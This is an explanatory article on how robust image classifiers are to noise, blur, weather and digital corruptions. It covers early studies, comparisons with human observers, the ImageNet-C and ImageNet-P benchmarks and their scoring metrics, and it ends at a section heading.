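# Robustness of Image Classifiers to Common Corruptions and Perturbations

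## What is corruption robustness, and why was it studied?

Corruption robustness is an image classifier's ability to recognise what a picture shows despite degradation such as sensor noise, camera shake, fog or heavy compression. An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category, such as "teapot" or "golden retriever", from a fixed list. Since the early 2010s the best classifiers have been neural networks, which within a few years matched or beat people on the standard test photographs. Studies between 2016 and 2018 then found that the same networks did much worse than people on blurred or noisy photographs, and research on corruption robustness grew from those findings.

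### How a classifier is trained and tested

A neural network is a stack of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs $\mathbf{x}$ by weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds a constant $b$, and passes the result through a nonlinear function $\phi$, which Dodge and Karam (2016) write as $\phi(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}+b)$ in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. The first layer takes in the pixels, and the last produces one probability per category. During training, a cost function measures how far these probabilities are from the correct labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight to lower the cost. Most of the work described here uses ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, and 50,000 validation images that researchers hold back for testing.

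Clean error is the share of uncorrupted test images that the network gets wrong. Unless otherwise stated, this is top-1 error, which counts only the network's first choice. Some older papers report top-5 accuracy, partly because many photographs contain more than one object. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right category is among the network's five most probable.

Clean error is a good guide to performance on images like those in the test set, which closely resemble the training images. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) pointed out that ImageNet's pictures are ones people chose to upload to the photo-sharing site Flickr, often after taking several shots and keeping the best. Blurred and badly exposed photos are mostly not uploaded, so a network could fail badly on blurred images with little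 effect on its clean error. This matters for robots and surveillance cameras, which can't choose their best shots.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each unit responds to a small neighbourhood and every position uses the same weights. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. Vision transformers became common only after the studies described below. Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the training images, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured ones. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning is a shorter second round on the task of interest, starting from the pretrained weights.

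A web-scale dataset contains hundreds of millions of images or more, collected from the internet with little filtering. LAION is the best-known public example. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on such data, emphasises that blur and digital artefacts are common on the web. This difference from ImageNet matters because models trained on web-scale data may already have seen blurry photographs during training.

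### Four families of corruption, and a definition

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) sorted common corruptions into four families. Noise is random error in the pixel values, like the error a camera produces in dim light. Blur appears when the lens is out of focus or the camera moves during the exposure. Weather covers snow, fog, frost on the lens, and changes in brightness with the daylight. The digital family is more varied and includes the blocky artefacts of JPEG compression, the pixelation that comes from enlarging a low-resolution image, low contrast, and local stretching of the image.

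Their definition of robustness to these things is an average. Let $f$ be the classifier, let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which images $x$ and their labels $y$ come, and let $C$ be a set of corruptions, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right].$$

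Corruption robustness is a classifier's expected accuracy on corrupted images. To estimate it, researchers draw a corruption $c$, apply it to a test image, check whether the classifier still gives the right label, and average over images and corruptions. The result depends on $C$, the distribution from which corruptions are drawn. Nobody has measured how often cameras encounter fog or bit errors, so in practice researchers choose a list of corruptions and weight them equally. Much of the later debate in this field is about whether a given list deserves the trust people place in it.

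Corruption robustness differs from adversarial robustness, which was for years the default meaning of "robustness" in the machine-learning literature. In the adversarial setting, an attacker adds a small pattern $\delta$, computed to make a particular classifier fail, and robustness is the classifier's accuracy under the worst such pattern within a size limit $b$. Hendrycks and Dietterich write this as $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta)=y)$, though the attacker usually chooses a new $\delta$ for each image. The adversarial pattern is typically too faint for a person to see, whereas a corruption can be obvious. Corruptions such as fog also don't depend on the classifier's weights. A single successful pattern counts as an adversarial failure, but corruption robustness is an average, which rare failures barely change. Dodge and Karam argued that ordinary degradation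 matters because a deployed system is unlikely to meet carefully optimised noise and very likely to meet a cheap sensor. That reasoning is fair for a phone camera but less so for a content filter, which people have a motive to fool.

### First measurements on blur and noise

In 2016, Dodge and Karam degraded 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each category, in five ways: Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, reduced contrast, JPEG compression, and JPEG2000 compression. They tested four pretrained convolutional networks on the degraded images. These included an implementation of AlexNet, whose success in ImageNet's yearly contest had drawn attention to deep learning, and the deeper VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

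Compression did little harm until it became extreme. With JPEG, accuracy began to fall only below a quality setting of 10 out of 100. Reduced contrast also had little effect, but moderate blur or noise lowered accuracy significantly. Noise with a standard deviation of 90, on a 0 to 255 pixel scale, brought average accuracy below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. The deeper networks did somewhat better under noise, but all four lost accuracy.

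A drop in accuracy like this may occur because the degraded image no longer contains the information needed to name the object, in which case no classifier could do better, or because the information is still there but the network cannot use it.

Vasiljevic and colleagues tested the second possibility by including blurred images in a network's training. They fine-tuned VGG-16, pretrained on sharp photographs, for three passes through ImageNet's training set, with a different mixture of blurs for each version. They simulated defocus with disk-shaped filters, subject motion with straight-line filters and camera shake with random curved paths. The table gives top-5 accuracy, in per cent, for four of their networks. "Strong defocus" means a disk with a radius of 8 pixels on an image whose shorter side is 384 pixels.

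| Test images | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on strong defocus only | Fine-tuned on sharp images and four strengths of defocus | Fine-tuned on sharp images and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 16.1 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 60.5 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 28.0 | 80.7 | 88.5 |

In the second row, a network that scored 61% on heavily defocused images reached 87% or 88% after a little training on such images. This mostly answers the question about information, since the images had contained enough for the network to reach that accuracy. In the third column of numbers, accuracy recovers almost completely, with very little loss on sharp photographs.

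The second column shows that a network fine-tuned only on strong defocus became excellent at recognising images with strong defocus but lost most of its ability to recognise sharp photographs. The figures also show how robustness depends on $C$. If $C$ contains only strong defocus, this network has a robustness of 88.4% and looks far better than the original. If $C$ contains the three blurs in the table with equal weight, it scores 59.0%, below the original's 71.1%.

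Vasiljevic and colleagues found that training on defocus blur (with sharp images mixed in) raised accuracy on camera shake by almost twelve points, and that training on camera shake helped with every type of blur they tested. But defocus training made accuracy on horizontal motion a little worse, probably because, as they explain, defocus removes fine detail equally in all directions while linear motion removes it in one. Hendrycks and Dietterich later cited the paper as evidence that fine-tuning on one type of blur does not carry over to others, which is a slightly harsh reading of these results.

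### Comparisons with people

Researchers can also find out whether a degraded image is still recognisable by showing it to people. For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to sort photographs into ten breeds of dog. They chose dogs so that the categories would be hard to tell apart. Participants first browsed 25 example photographs per breed. They then saw each test image at its worst level of blur or noise, and saw a milder version only if they got it wrong, so that they could not use their memory of a clearer version to identify a degraded one. Dodge and Karam tested three networks, VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, with the same procedure.

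People and networks were about equal on clean photographs (people averaged 92.9% on the validation images, excluding one participant who scored 8%), but people did much better on degraded ones. Fine-tuning the networks on blur or noise narrowed the gap but did not close it. There was little correlation between the confusions made by people and by networks, and at high levels of degradation the networks without fine-tuning put most images into one or two breeds regardless of the dog's actual breed. The experiment was small and the dataset contained only 250 training images, so it was weak evidence that fine-tuned networks are worse than people.

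Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with neural networks on a much larger scale, with 82,880 trials in a controlled laboratory. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. Observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by patterned noise to cut off further visual processing, and then clicked on a category. Across twelve image manipulations, three networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs matched people on minor colour changes but did worse on everything else. The gap was small for low contrast and larger for blur, rotation and noise. Under strong noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, classified almost every image as a bottle.

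Then they trained networks from scratch on the degraded images. Each network far outperformed the human observers on the manipulation it was trained on, so the earlier shortfall after fine-tuning was probably due more to how Dodge and Karam had trained their networks than to any limit of the architecture. But the networks had trouble with other manipulations. One trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, even though the two look much alike to humans.

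Training on a variety of distortions did not make a network robust to noise it had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on every manipulation in their training experiment except one of the two types of noise, then tested it on the one they had left out. It scored between 11% and 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing among the 16 categories and above 70% for a network trained on that noise. They concluded that augmenting training data with distortions might never be enough, since nobody can train on every distortion that might occur.

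Later work has qualified both findings. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that training with carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise does help on corruptions the network has never seen. The 2018 failure to generalize was therefore real for the noises and training recipe tested, but it doesn't hold in general. *LAION-C* includes 11,400 laboratory trials with people on a newer set of distortions, where the best models often did better than the best human observers, so the earlier human advantage applies only to the networks of the 2010s.

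### A commercial system

All of these experiments used networks that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) instead tested a product, an online service that labels images customers send it. The researchers added impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise to 100 ImageNet photographs, starting at 5% of pixel values and increasing it in steps of 5 percentage points until none of the service's labels were related to the original ones. This took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for every image. The service labeled a teapot with 10% noise "Biology". Hiding faces from the service took more noise, 23.8% on average.

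The paper calls this an attack, but the noise was random and was added without any knowledge of the model, so it counts as a corruption under the definition above. The 14.25% is the noise level at which the output became useless, not an error rate, so it cannot be compared with the accuracy figures from the other studies. Applying a noise filter first restored most of the original labels, but Hosseini and colleagues knew which noise they had added and chose the filter to suit it. Vasiljevic and colleagues had found a similar limit with blur. Removing the blur before classification worked about as well as fine-tuning, but only if the exact blur was known, and it took about four minutes per image. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) describes the service as more robust than it had been a few years earlier, but still found that a rotated photograph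 could get different labels from the upright one.

### The size of the problem

By 2018 the evidence for the weakness was solid, but the results were hard to compare because each group chose its own corruptions and strengths. They also measured accuracy on different tasks: one group used top-5 accuracy over 1,000 categories, another used ten dog breeds, and another used 16 broad classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C largely to make results comparable. It applies a fixed set of 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images. Most papers that use it report results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on clean ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured its clean error at 23.9%. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained the same architecture with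 ordinary augmentation and found an average error of 58.1% over the ImageNet-C corruptions. The two figures come from separate training runs, but that matters little for a gap this wide.

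## How do ImageNet-C and similar benchmarks work?

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This gives 75 corrupted copies of every image, or 3.75 million in total. Researchers run an already trained network on the copies and count its mistakes. Each copy has the same label as its original, so any rise above the error on the clean images comes from the corruption.

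### Making the corrupted images

The noise family contains Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The blur family contains defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur. The weather family contains snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital family contains contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption is a short program with its own constants for each severity. The constants below come from YAMLE, a software library that reuses Hendrycks and Dietterich's code with small changes.

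Shot noise imitates the graininess of light, which reaches a sensor as separate photons. The program scales a pixel value $x$ to lie between 0 and 1, draws a random count $k$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $xc$, and replaces the pixel with $k/c$. The result equals $x$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x/c}$. In effect, $c$ is the number of photons a white pixel collects. It is 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3 at severities 1 to 5. For a mid-grey pixel, the standard deviation rises from 0.09 to 0.41, and at severity 5 each colour channel can take only four values.

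Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average over a disk around it. The disk's radius grows from 3 to 10 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, so the average covers about 30 pixels at severity 1 and about 320 at severity 5.

ImageNet-C simulates fog by blending each photograph with its own random cloud pattern. The diamond-square algorithm generates the pattern. It starts from the corners of a square, sets each midpoint to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this on ever smaller squares with ever smaller offsets. The resulting pattern $m$ has values between 0 and 1. If the brightest pixel in the photograph is 1, a pixel with value $x$ becomes $(x+am)/(1+a)$, where $a$ is 1.5 at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5. This reduces the contrast of the original scene to 40% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. The cloud also gets rougher as severity increases.

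The JPEG corruption compresses the image at a quality of 25, 18, 15, 10 or 7 out of 100, depending on the severity. Dodge and Karam had seen little harm above a quality of 10, and JPEG is one of the gentler corruptions in ImageNet-C. AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 60.7% on JPEG and 92.3% on impulse noise. Severity levels are not matched across corruptions, so severity 3 of fog may not be as damaging as severity 3 of JPEG.

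*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the corruption often hides the object. If so, some of the error at that level comes from information missing from the image rather than from a weakness of the network.

### The validation corruptions and the rule on training

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, because a network trained on them will look more robust than it is. Researchers may add other training datasets, use the usual cropping and mirroring, and train on other distortions such as uniform noise. Anyone who trains on the test corruptions should say so clearly.

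ImageNet-C also includes four extra corruptions, one per family, for researchers to use when choosing between versions of a method. The other 15 are meant only for the final test. Of the extra four, speckle noise is stronger where the pixel is brighter. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving less weight to distant ones. Spatter covers parts of the picture with rain or mud, as on a dirty lens, and saturate makes colours stronger or weaker.

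Using separate validation corruptions protects against tuning directly on the test, but not against tuning on something very similar. Gaussian blur and defocus blur differ only in the shape of the averaging window, so a method tuned on the first will probably do well on the second. The four validation corruptions are therefore poor stand-ins for strictly held-out corruptions, meaning ones unlike anything used in training or tuning. The training rule has a similar gap. Rusak and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 test corruptions, so their gains on the noise family need to be considered separately from their gains on the rest.

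### CIFAR-10-C and the later benchmarks

CIFAR-10-C is the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten categories, each 32 pixels on a side. The project's README recommends it for quick experiments (Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* holds a copy). It uses the same corruption programs as ImageNet-C but with milder settings, since a small picture has less detail to lose. JPEG quality goes from 80 down to 40, so even severity 5 of JPEG compression is gentler than severity 1 in ImageNet-C, and the defocus disk never exceeds a radius of 1.5 pixels. Errors on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C at the same severity are therefore not comparable.

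There is also some confusion about which corruptions belong to the test. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) counts 19 corruptions in CIFAR-C but 15 in ImageNet-C, where the other four are kept for validation. An average over all 19 on CIFAR-10-C includes the four meant for tuning, so a reported score is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the number of corruptions.

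Several later benchmarks copy the design. ImageNet-C-bar uses ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the originals, and LAION-C uses new distortions meant for models trained on web-scale data. ImageNet-3DCC uses scene geometry, so that fog or blur can depend on distance. Continuously Changing Corruptions applies corruptions in pairs and gradually changes their strength. ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published alongside ImageNet-C, tests whether predictions stay stable under very small changes.

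### From errors to a score

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error divides the network's total by AlexNet's:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Some corruptions are harder than others, and *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) explains that dividing by AlexNet's error makes them contribute about equally to the average.

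A network with a low clean error starts with an advantage on corrupted images too. To separate the damage from this head start, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error first:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}.$$

The relative mCE is the average of these over the 15 corruptions.

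In an invented example, AlexNet has a clean error of 43.5% and errors of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95% at a corruption's five severities. A newer model has a clean error of 24% and errors of 35, 50, 65, 78 and 87%. The five errors add up to 395 for AlexNet and 315 for the newer model, so the newer model's corruption error (CE) is 315/395, or 79.7%. Subtracting five times the clean error from each total leaves 177.5 for AlexNet and 195 for the newer model, so the relative CE is 195/177.5, or 109.9%. The newer model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every severity, but its accuracy falls further from its clean level, by an average of 39 percentage points compared with 35.5 for AlexNet.

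### The 2019 results

Real networks showed the same pattern. All the networks in this table had trained only on clean ImageNet.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
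| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the clean error nearly halved and the mCE fell by 23 points, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the mCE had improved mostly because clean accuracy had, and that robustness in itself had barely changed.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's conclusion holds from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but not for the last three rows. DenseNet and ResNeXt reuse or combine more features within each layer, and both have a relative mCE well below 100. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE. They reported these exceptions themselves, and suggested that corruption robustness might track progress in learned representations better than clean error does.

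They also tried removing noise from each image before classification. This raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. A benchmark containing only noise would not have shown this.

The "barely changed" result may depend partly on how change is measured. Hendrycks and Dietterich also published AlexNet's average error on each corruption, so multiplying a model's CE by that error recovers the model's plain error. The ResNet-50 figures below are approximate because the published CE values are rounded.

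| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error on ImageNet-C | 78.9% | about 61% |
| Rise in error | 35 points | 37 points |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 37% | 51% |
| Corrupted error divided by clean error | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The two networks are about equally fragile when measured by the rise in error, which agrees with the relative mCE. ResNet-50 is clearly more robust by the share of accuracy kept, but clearly less robust by the ratio of errors. All three measures are in use. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of tissue images in pathology, calls the ratio in the last row "relative corruption error", so "rCE" can refer to different measures in different papers.

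The rise in error may be misleading here because an error rate can't exceed 100%. AlexNet starts at 43.5%, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 points, and on impulse noise it rises by 49. ResNet-50's error can rise by 76 points. This limit makes a network with high initial error look more robust than it is. The share of accuracy kept doesn't have this problem, and by that measure robustness did improve from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

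### Does the choice of reference model matter?

The choice of AlexNet as the baseline affects how much each corruption counts toward the mCE. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise, so a percentage point of error on brightness moves the mCE about 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, but this is true only for a single corruption, where changing the baseline multiplies every network's CE by the same number.

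Suppose model A has an error of 80% on impulse noise and 40% on brightness, while model B has 75% and 44%. B has the lower average error, 59.5% against 60%, and would also have the lower mean CE if the reference classifier were always wrong. But with AlexNet's errors as the reference, A has the lower mean CE over the two corruptions, 78.7 against 79.6.

The relative mCE weights corruptions more unevenly, because it divides by the rise in AlexNet's error, which is only 13 points on brightness but 48.8 on impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a network designed to have few parameters, has a relative CE of 229 on JPEG, where AlexNet's error rises by only 17 points. That one corruption accounts for almost half of the gap between SqueezeNet's relative mCE of 117.9 and AlexNet's 100.

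*Noisy Learning for Neural ODEs Acts as a Robustness Locus Widening* (2022) raises another objection to AlexNet, that a reference of fixed depth could distort comparisons with neural ODEs, whose depth adapts to the input. This seems mistaken, or at least overstated, because AlexNet enters the formula only as 15 constants (16 for the relative version, which also uses its clean error) that are the same for every network tested. The real concern is how those constants weight the corruptions. A simple remedy is to report the plain average error next to the mCE, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does.

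### Stored files and inconsistent reporting

The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. Some researchers apply the corruption programs in memory instead, without that compression. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the released files are significantly harder to classify than images corrupted in memory by the same programs. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because it comes as uncompressed arrays.

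The README strongly recommends the stored files, so that everyone tests on exactly the same pixels. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats stored images and images corrupted in memory as separate tests, and reports "in memory" and "on disk" versions of most corruptions side by side. Either practice works, but comparing a score from stored images with one from images corrupted in memory causes problems.

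Differences between baselines also make mCE scores hard to compare. The training method Patch Uniform reached an mCE of 74.3, a gain of 6.3 points over its developers' own ResNet-50, which scored 80.6. On the project's leaderboard, the gain looks like only 2.4 points because the standard ResNet-50 there scores 76.7. Wang and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with 80.1% clean accuracy and an mCE of 68.0. These three baselines span 12.6 points, since the name ResNet-50 specifies a network's layers but not how it was trained.

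Wang and colleagues also collected ImageNet-C results for 25 methods from the papers that proposed them. Fifteen papers reported only an mCE, seven reported only an average error, and three reported both. Dividing the average error by AlexNet's 78.9% should give roughly the mCE, and it does for two of the three methods with both figures. The third has an average error of 46.2%, which would give an mCE of about 59, but its reported mCE is 68. An mCE of 68 corresponds to an average error near 54%, or an accuracy near 46%, so the 46.2% is probably an accuracy in the wrong column. To get comparable figures, Wang and colleagues re-tested many networks in one framework, with the same AlexNet as the reference.

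### Corruptions that overlap

Even with consistent reporting, ImageNet-C's list of 15 corruptions has a weakness. If training against one corruption also helps with seven others, a method that handles that one gains on eight corruptions at once. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tried to measure this overlap in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*.

They define the robustness of a model $m$ to a corruption $c$ as $R^m_c=A_c/A_{\mathrm{clean}}$, its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. For two corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$ they train three copies of a network. One copy, $m_1$, sees $c_1$ on half of its training images, another, $m_2$, sees $c_2$ on half of them, and the standard copy sees only clean images. The overlap score is

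$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

The left-hand fraction is the gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, divided by the gain from training on $c_2$ itself. If the standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy under $c_2$, and training on $c_1$ raises this to 60% while training on $c_2$ raises it to 80%, the fraction is one half. The right-hand fraction swaps the corruptions. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption is as good as training on both, and 0 means that training on one doesn't help with the other.

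Laugros and colleagues computed the overlap scores for all pairs of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using a 100-category subset of ImageNet and two architectures, which gave very similar results. The noises overlap strongly with one another, and all the corruptions that damage fine texture (the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG) overlap significantly. Brightness overlaps much less. So although every corruption has a weight of 1/15, blur counts for more than brightness in practice, because a gain on one blur tends to bring gains on several other corruptions.

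They then split the benchmark into two groups. The texture group has the three noises, four blurs and pixelation, and the other has the remaining seven corruptions. They tested a standard ResNet-50 and four networks made more robust by augmentation on ImageNet-C. They also added two corruptions that don't overlap with any of the 15. "Border" covers the edges of the image with a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a random square. The table gives average CE, where lower is better.

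| Network | Texture group | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Trained partly on stylised images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four networks improved more on the texture group. The difference was largest for ANT, the noise-trained network of Rusak and colleagues, which got about five sixths of its improvement in mCE from those eight corruptions. All but AugMix also did worse than the standard network on border and obstruction.

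The score is good evidence that ImageNet-C counts some kinds of robustness several times. Whether that is a fault is partly a matter of judgement. Laugros and colleagues say that robustness to several blurs is not worth more than robustness to changes in lighting, but a camera on a moving robot may well encounter blur more often than glare. Without measurements of how often each corruption occurs, weighting families equally is as arbitrary as weighting corruptions equally. The result on uncovered corruptions is harder to dismiss, because a good mCE would not have revealed a weakness to obstruction.

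### Other ways to score

An mCE combines 75 error rates into one number. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) recommends also plotting accuracy against severity. Its main argument comes from adversarial robustness, where two groups had reached opposite conclusions about whether transformers beat convolutional networks because they had tested at different attack strengths. With corruptions, which model is better can also depend on severity. The model in the earlier invented example had errors of 35, 50, 65, 78 and 87%. Another model with errors of 50, 58, 64, 69 and 74% has the same total, 315, and so the same CE of 79.7%. The first model is better under light corruption and the second under heavy corruption, which the curve shows but the CE does not.

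One can also report accuracy on the worst corruption instead of the average, $\min_{c\in C}\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)$. This still doesn't measure adversarial robustness, because the corruptions aren't chosen to defeat a particular network. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which studies predictions from sensor data rather than images, shows why the worst case can matter, since a method can lower the average error under faults and still fail badly in one case. Similarly, SqueezeNet's 2019 mCE of 104.4 looks only slightly worse than AlexNet's, but its CE on JPEG is 134. The weakness of the worst-case measure is that it depends entirely on the list of corruptions, so adding one very harsh corruption makes every network look equally bad.

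Probabilistic robustness asks about each image separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for an image $x$ with label $y$ as

$$PR(x,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim \Pr(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\right],$$

the probability that the network is still right after a random change $\delta$ of size at most $\gamma$. Adversarial robustness asks whether any harmful $\delta$ exists within that limit, and probabilistic robustness asks how common the harmful ones are.

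Two classifiers with the same corruption robustness can make different kinds of mistakes. For example, one might be right on every noisy version of 90% of the images and always wrong on the rest, while another is right on 90% of the noisy versions of every image. Both have a corruption robustness of 90%, but a person who can take a second photograph would much prefer the second classifier, because a retake will usually fix its mistakes. ImageNet-C can't be used to distinguish the two, because it stores only one random draw of the noise for each image and severity.

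*PRBench* covers 229 models on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose did, but it lowered clean accuracy. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, applied the measure to natural corruptions of images of colon and rectal tissue. A ResNet-18 with 90.7% clean accuracy had a probabilistic robustness of 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. A ResNet-50 reached 72.3% and 40.7%. The definition of probabilistic robustness fits this use less well because it assumes a small change added to the pixels, and visible motion blur is a larger change. The figures seem to measure something close to ordinary accuracy over randomly drawn corruptions, which is useful but closer to the quantity Hendrycks and Dietterich defined than the new name suggests.

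## Do predictions stay the same under very small image changes?

A classifier in a phone or a robot receives a stream of nearly identical images, and an answer that keeps changing from one frame to the next is a fault even if every frame is sharp. ImageNet-C doesn't test for this, so Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a second quantity, perturbation robustness. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a set of very small changes $\varepsilon$, weighted by frequency like the corruptions in $C$. Perturbation robustness is

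$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\right)\right].$$

The formula compares the classifier's predictions on the changed and original images, without using the correct label $y$. A classifier that predicts "teapot" for every image therefore has perfect perturbation robustness, so stability is only useful alongside accuracy.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

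ImageNet-P turns each ImageNet validation image into ten sequences of more than 30 frames, one for each of ten perturbations. In the motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before. In the translation sequence, for example, the picture slides from right to left one pixel at a time. In the Gaussian noise and shot noise sequences, each frame is the clean image with faint noise added, and the frames have no natural order.

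The flip probability is the share of steps at which the network's top answer changes. Let $S$ be the set of sequences for perturbation $p$, and let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the frames of a sequence $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{\text{number of steps } j\geq 2 \text{ with } f(x_j)\neq f(x_{j-1})}{n-1}.$$

For the two noise perturbations, the formula compares each frame with the clean first frame, so $f(x_1)$ replaces $f(x_{j-1})$. The flip rate is a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average flip rate over the ten perturbations. A lower mFR is better.

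On scaling sequences, where the object gets slightly larger or smaller in each frame, a ResNet-18 changes its top prediction between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time, or almost five times over 30 steps. A person would see the same object throughout. AlexNet changes its prediction 23.53% of the time, so the ResNet-18's flip rate, which is measured relative to AlexNet, is 15.6/23.53, or 66%.

Dividing by AlexNet's rates weights the perturbations unequally, as it does for the mCE, but much more strongly. AlexNet's prediction flips on 4.89% of brightness steps and 30.06% of noisy frames in the shot-noise sequences, so a one-percentage-point change in flip rate on brightness moves the mFR about six times as much as the same change on shot noise.

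### Stability and accuracy under corruption can diverge

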